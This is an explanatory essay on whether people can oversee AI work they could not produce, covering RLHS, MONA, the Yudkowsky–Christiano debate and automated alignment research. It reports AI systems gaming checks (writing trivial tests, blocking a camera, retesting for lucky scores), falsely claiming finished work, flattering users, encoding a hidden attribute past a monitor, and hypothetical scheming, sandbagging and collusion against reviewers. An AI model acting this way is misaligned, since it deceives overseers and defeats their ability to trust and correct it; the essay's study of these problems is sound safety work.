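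*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an imaginary store. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see details about three products that the customer could not see. When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

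Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
3. The customer rates the chatbot after learning this.
4. The chatbot trains on these ratings.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If the program that predicts the results has no access to what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve the predicted results by making false promises.

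A larger language model played the customers during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try the finished chatbots, 100 for each version. They measured how much each person benefited on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
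|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before the results came in, people liked the two chatbots about equally. But the first chatbot's customers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

The fault was unusually easy to reveal because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they never learned whether they had missed a good purchase. RLHS would also help less with a fault like the air conditioner's, unless the simulation included the warm air in the other rooms and the customer understood where it came from. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need a more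 elaborate simulation. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the method.

### Approving each step in advance

The other method avoids learning from results because the AI system may be able to manipulate them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, developed at Google DeepMind. It changes how a system gets credit for each step of a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning:

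credit for a step = its immediate reward + the rewards expected from all later steps

In MONA:

credit for a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval of it

The overseer, a person or another program, approves a step based on how useful it expects the step to be later, without seeing what the step leads to. The system can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The system gains nothing from an early step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

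Farquhar and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

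In the second task, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary whether to approve the loan. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary, so the model with ordinary training learned to convey it through the tone instead. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it described a very low ratio of debt to income. For an otherwise identical applicant who was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect this, and anyone judging the model by the accuracy of its decisions would have thought it excellent. Changing the nationality made no such difference to the model trained with MONA.

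The third task resembles the diamond in the vault. A simple program moves boxes around a grid and is supposed to push one into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the program can block the camera with one box and score twice. In the published results of one version, the program with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games. With MONA, it never cheated and did what the researchers intended 99.9% of the time. Blocking the camera raises the score only later, so MONA did not reward the program for doing it.

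The approval must not depend on real or simulated results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the model being trained began to hide nationality in its summaries again. They cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback methods such as RLHS. The overseer could see from the simulated results that the loan decisions were right, but not that they were based on nationality. In Liang and colleagues' store, the simulated results did include the fault, so hindsight helped.

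MONA has a corresponding weakness, because a system can still gain approval by making a single step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent a chatbot from flattering users or telling them what they want to hear, since it can do either in a single answer. The false promises about televisions are a problem of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with other methods that help people judge individual steps.

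MONA also gives up some good solutions. A system trained this way would probably not learn to play move 37, because the move surprised even the experts. It could still learn solutions that people recognize as good on inspection or after the system explains them, since an overseer doesn't need to be able to think of a step to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable systems whose cheating people might not detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough.

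In the main MONA experiments, the overseer's approval was well suited to the task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it in the camera game with approval from simple programs that had learned from examples to tell intended behavior from cheating. In the best trial, the system never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. More training might have made the system better at the task or better at cheating. It usually failed to get even one box into the hole, so it had little chance to discover that it could score with two.

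## Whether recognition can replace foresight in the argument about AI safety

An overseer can approve a step without having been able to think of it. If people could rely on approval like this, they could use AI systems for tasks that are beyond them. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, the MIRI essay, that they can't do so for the tasks that matter most. Written out in steps, an argument like his goes as follows:

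1. Tasks that would transform the world need solutions that people could not produce themselves.
2. People cannot foresee solutions that they could not produce.
3. If people cannot foresee a solution, they cannot vet it before using it.
4. If a solution could have enormous consequences, it is unsafe to use it without vetting it.

If all four premises are true, it is unsafe to use AI for tasks that would transform the world.

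A judge who recognizes a good solution by inspecting it, or after someone explains it, has vetted a solution they did not foresee, which is impossible if premise 3 is true. The dormitory organizer does this with a colleague's list of names. A judge who recognizes a good solution only after it is used is not a counterexample to premise 3, because nobody vetted the solution beforehand. But this case may cast doubt on premise 4, since it can be safe to try an unvetted solution if people will notice when it goes wrong and can undo the harm. For example, people often cook from unfamiliar recipes because they can taste the soup and throw it out if it is bad.

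### Whether the important tasks are beyond people

Yudkowsky's case for premise 1 starts from his prediction that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with an AI system, five others will be able to as well. Somebody would therefore have to use a safe system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a *pivotal act*. To show how much power this would take, he gives the example of destroying every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI, though he says he doesn't advocate it. People have no way of doing anything so drastic themselves, so the system would have to work out how.

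Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks that AI systems could lower the risk through many small contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how dangerous an unsafe system would be, and that the idea of a single decisive act is misguided. He also expects AI systems to transform the world through their speed and low cost well before they need to understand much that people don't. A thousand competent engineers working a hundred times faster than usual could design a power station in days, and other engineers could still follow the drawings. People could have produced the same design with more time. The judges' main difficulty would be the amount of work to check, as it was with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

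Premise 1 is therefore true of some tasks, but nobody has shown that it is true of every task that would make the world safer. That depends on whether a pivotal act is necessary, and judging this requires predictions about companies and governments as much as about AI.

Premise 2 is harder to dispute. Anyone who could foresee a solution in full detail could produce it by writing it down. But people can often say in advance what features a solution must have. A factory owner who could never design a better press can still require, before seeing any designs, that opening the guard cuts the power.

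### Yudkowsky's defense of premise 3

Yudkowsky thinks people could not check a powerful system's plans, because it would consider options they wouldn't and act in a world nobody fully understands. Its plans would also depend on something people don't know, even if that is only the fact that the planned actions lead to the result people want. He concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable" in a way that would make it safe to use.

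A plan can depend on a fact the judges don't know and still be checkable. Someone who didn't know that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Ignorance is a serious obstacle only when the missing facts are too many or too strange for anyone to teach the judges in time, as the facts about electricity would be for the medieval observer.

The point about the real world is stronger. Someone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but can't tell from a new weedkiller's label what it will do to every well. To judge a plan that affects the whole world, a person would also have to consider how other people would respond.

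Yudkowsky would, however, accept a system that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A judge would therefore only have to rule out a plan's catastrophic effects, not understand all of its effects. That is easier but can still be very hard because, as with the factory press, it requires showing that something never happens, or at least that it is unlikely.

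### Christiano's answer

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it conflicts with practical experience in research and development, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. The outputs he has in mind include contributions to alignment research. Unlike a plan that an AI system carries out itself, a research paper usually does little until somebody acts on it. People can spend months reading it, repeating its experiments and showing it to critics.

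Research experience is good evidence about what people can check, but most of it comes from work where people could survive their mistakes. A physicist who accepts a wrong theory can discover the error in the next experiment. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people won't get unlimited attempts at controlling a very powerful system. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it in time.

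Christiano accepts that people could not check some outputs at all. He lists the difficulty of a system that tampers with its sensors by using facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognize the tampering, even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time. He also lists a harmful action that, for many years, has no consequences people could understand. He and Yudkowsky agree that such outputs are possible but disagree about whether the outputs people can check would be useful enough.

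### Honest and deceptive authors

Some reasons to doubt that people can check a plan apply whoever wrote it. Even an honest AI system could propose a plan whose effects people couldn't trace, because the world is complicated. Other reasons apply only if the author is trying to deceive people. Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't be sure they understood all the effects of a plan by an unaligned human who was as smart as they were and "trying to fool you". He also warns that a system that understands its situation could choose its outputs to mislead people about its intentions or intelligence.

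In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people get hold of a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that actually work. He thinks they could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, so he evidently believes that people could understand and use solutions they could not have found in time. But they would be relying on the book being genuine. A deceptive AI system might write a book that looked equally good, and readers who could follow both might not know which to trust.

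Christiano's evidence from research mostly concerns authors who wanted to be right, or at least didn't want the project to fail. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes that people who evaluate physics or biology have generally not had to deal with much sabotage. Their record is therefore better evidence that people can catch honest mistakes than that they can catch ones hidden on purpose.

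Christiano relies on different arguments to deal with deception. He thinks that systems trained mainly for research are likely to surpass people at research no later than they do at manipulation, and that developers can train other systems to raise good objections. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent systems to cooperate with each other against people. He imagines one system designing microscopic machines and another checking the design. Even if their goals differed, the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let the design through. Christiano replies that developers don't need to rely on the systems' own incentives to compete, because training can keep selecting the ones that raise the best objections. Nobody can yet test either prediction on systems as capable as the ones Yudkowsky describes.

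### Leike's case for delegating alignment research

Alignment research is a good test of premise 3, because people often propose it as a task for AI that would be both useful and checkable. Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (March 2022) suggested building a system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things at once. It also wouldn't need to act in the world or use the open internet.

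In the 2022 post, Leike asked what the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future language model might look like. He finds it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and later told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that this was one reason for his optimism.

A million ideas are useful only if the judge rarely accepts bad ones. Suppose 100 of the million are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. The judge would accept 90 good ideas and about 10,000 bad ones. A stricter judge who accepted only 10% of the good ideas, but no more than one in a million of the bad ones, would accept 10 good ideas and at most about 1 bad one. In the comments on his post, Leike argues that avoiding false acceptance matters much more than avoiding missed good proposals, because people can compensate for the missed ones by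 using more computing power. He thinks people are unlikely to avoid false acceptance reliably on their own, but is more hopeful about people with AI assistance.

One reader objected that a system selected for producing proposals that look promising will also learn to fool its reviewers. Another used invented numbers to suggest how large the problem could be. Suppose that 2<sup>200</sup> possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, but only 2<sup>100</sup> of them are correct. A system that chose one of the promising documents at random would have about a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of choosing a correct one. The reader's argument was that most documents that look right will be wrong.

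The reply was that the count of persuasive but wrong documents applies equally to human authors. Human proposals for alignment may often be wrong, but far less often than the count would suggest, because people don't choose at random from everything that would sound convincing. A defender of the count answered that human authors can also examine and trust the reasoning behind their own proposals, instead of relying only on the finished document. If so, how an author chooses among persuasive documents matters more than how many of them are wrong.

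Leike also argues in the post that if people couldn't judge alignment proposals even with AI help, they would struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers too. That difficulty is real, but a proposal from a person who is trying to solve alignment is probably safer to accept than one from a system optimized to get the highest possible rating.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

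Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist could judge a string theory textbook by reading it and assessing its claims, which is *output-focused* evaluation. Someone who doesn't know the subject could instead look at the review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is *process-focused* evaluation.

Most judgments combine recognition and foresight. When a detective hears a detailed and consistent alibi, the details count in the suspect's favor partly because an ordinary person would find it hard to invent them. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could easily make it up. A manager reviewing code may be able to catch accidental bugs but not bugs that an employee has hidden. The manager then needs some other reason to think the employee is honest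 before relying on the review.

People can study how an AI system's behavior carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Suppose they can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They could train a system on the first level and test it on the second. A good result would be some evidence that it would also do well on the third. Researchers can also try to find out what a system is trying to do by examining its internal calculations.

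These methods are weakest in the case that matters most, when a system is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing power. Such a system might behave well on the tasks that people can check so that they trust it on the rest. If people can't rule this out, they need much stronger ways of judging the work itself. A scheming system could also withhold its best ideas, so even an excellent judge might correctly approve everything submitted and never learn that the system could have done better.

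### How much evidence different research provides

Some kinds of alignment research are much easier to judge than others. Carlsmith divides research by the evidence people can use to evaluate it.

| Type of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Whether a number improves | Making a model flatter users less often |
| Empirical | Experiments, predictions and how well they fit other results | Testing whether MONA reduces cheating |
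| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing about it | Analyzing the problem of the diamond in the vault |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical research, because sciences such as physics and biology have a good record of settling disagreements. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have argued about philosophy and politics for centuries and often still don't agree. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

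Empirical and conceptual research allow different degrees of recognition. In empirical research, a judge can often try an idea on a small scale and see what happens. But a judge of conceptual research has to recognize a good idea by inspecting it or hearing it explained, with no experiment to correct a mistaken first impression.

Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results using the system. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find the ones they had missed.

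He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances first. But he accepts that somebody would still have to combine many experimental results into a *safety case*, an argument that the system is safe enough to use. This is partly conceptual work, and a mistake in it could do much more harm than a mistake elsewhere, because a developer can repeat a failed training run but might not get to try again after a disaster caused by a flawed safety case.

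### Mistakes that nobody intended

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines how safety cases could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. In the plan it considers, each generation of AI systems that do research helps people estimate the chance that the next generation isn't scheming. If that chance is high enough, people put the new generation to work, including on assessing its successor. A convincing but mistaken estimate could lead them to deploy a dangerous system that they believe is safe.

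They expect such mistakes on what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where success has no clear criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. Saying whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it. It is much harder to judge from a system's behavior in tests what it would do with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, because nobody can safely give it that opportunity.

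Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues think an AI system's mistakes would be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. The system may also make errors that no person would make, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them. For instance, an AI system doing research might set up a test for scheming with a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. Later systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

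Even if every individual result is correct, people may combine the results badly. Suppose they initially think a new system is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a test that it passed. A system that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that this system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every time. The chance that this system is scheming is then about 9%, and another ten papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

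AIs that do research could make this problem worse because they may share training data and many habits, and they can produce far more papers than people can read. Reviewers might take many papers as strong evidence without noticing that the papers could all be wrong for the same reason.

Bowkis and colleagues make a mostly theoretical case, and they have not measured how often such mistakes occur in automated alignment research. They do cite related behavior on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. People can easily catch many errors like these today. To learn about subtler ones, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI help to find them.

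### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 is false as a claim about every solution people can't foresee. A computer can check a Lean proof of a theorem that no person knew how to prove, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions learned to find some of its moves. A narrower version of the premise is still true, because people can't reliably vet an unforeseen solution when they have no good test for it, especially if its author may be trying to deceive them.

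At least some alignment research seems to fall under this narrower claim. Yudkowsky says the field could not tell real progress from other work if it happened. Christiano is less pessimistic, but agrees that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on its main difficulties. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree about which existing work is good. This disagreement gives them reason to be cautious about their judgments of a machine's work, though it doesn't show that all of them are bad judges.

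People may get better at judging AI solutions, though it could take a lot of work. One of Leike's readers argued that recognizing a good encryption method, or an attack on one, is easier than inventing it. Another guessed in reply that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what attacks a good method must withstand, and pointed out that nobody knows how to prove AES secure. Both may be right, since a judge who already knows the relevant attacks can check a new design more easily than produce one, but the field first has to discover those attacks.

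### Automated researchers with scores to improve

If people can't judge an idea by inspecting it, they may be able to test it on something harmless. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported such an experiment, from Anthropic's fellowship program, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small language models. The failures included flattery, deception and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions.

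Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for testing. For every test, the program calculated:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to improve a kind of average across three to five tests. That average was zero if any test showed no improvement, so a method that worked against only one kind of jailbreak would score zero.

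For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. In audits where another AI system invented new situations, models trained with the selected methods nearly always behaved better than the originals. The methods also worked on larger models. When 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven.

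That comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The score reported for each AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

The success relied almost entirely on test scores, which determined the best methods, so nobody had to recognize a good method from its description. The agents also wrote a short paper about each method, and other copies of Claude checked that the code matched the paper. People had chosen the tests beforehand, after looking at about 25 examples and 25 answers from each one they considered. When agents had only one test to improve on, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

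The best methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These drops passed the experiment's check because the samples were too small to rule out chance, and a method failed only if the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by testing the same model again to try for a lucky score. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

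In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This gives some support to Leike's hope that one system could help align a more capable one. But this was again a success at raising a score, and Sonnet did not have to decide what the audit should measure.

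### The first critical try

The August 2026 experiment shows when premise 4 is false. The researchers could safely try unvetted training methods because the tests revealed many of the failures and a small model that turned out badly could be discarded. But a very capable system used in the real world might hide its failures, and people might be unable to undo what it had done.

Yudkowsky uses the term *first critical try* for the first use of a system that could kill everyone. Christiano agrees that people would have to get this use right the first time, but accuses Yudkowsky of confusing that claim with another, that people can't learn from failures beforehand. People can experiment on weaker systems, as Chen and colleagues did, and Christiano expects to learn a lot from such experiments.

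How much people can learn this way depends on whether dangerous systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in dangerous systems. He accepts that researchers could deliberately produce some of them earlier to study, but they would first have to predict which ones to produce. Christiano gives the example of a system that changes its behavior to look more aligned than it is. He thinks researchers can study this problem in advance, and that solving it will let them see other problems more clearly.

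Premise 4 is therefore strongest for solutions whose failures people would not notice or could not reverse. Small trials can make such solutions safer, but they can't remove the need for foresight. The agents in the August experiment could reduce deception because somebody had already thought of deception and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues note that if an alignment failure is new or rare, there may be no test for it, and without a test an automated researcher would have no score to improve.
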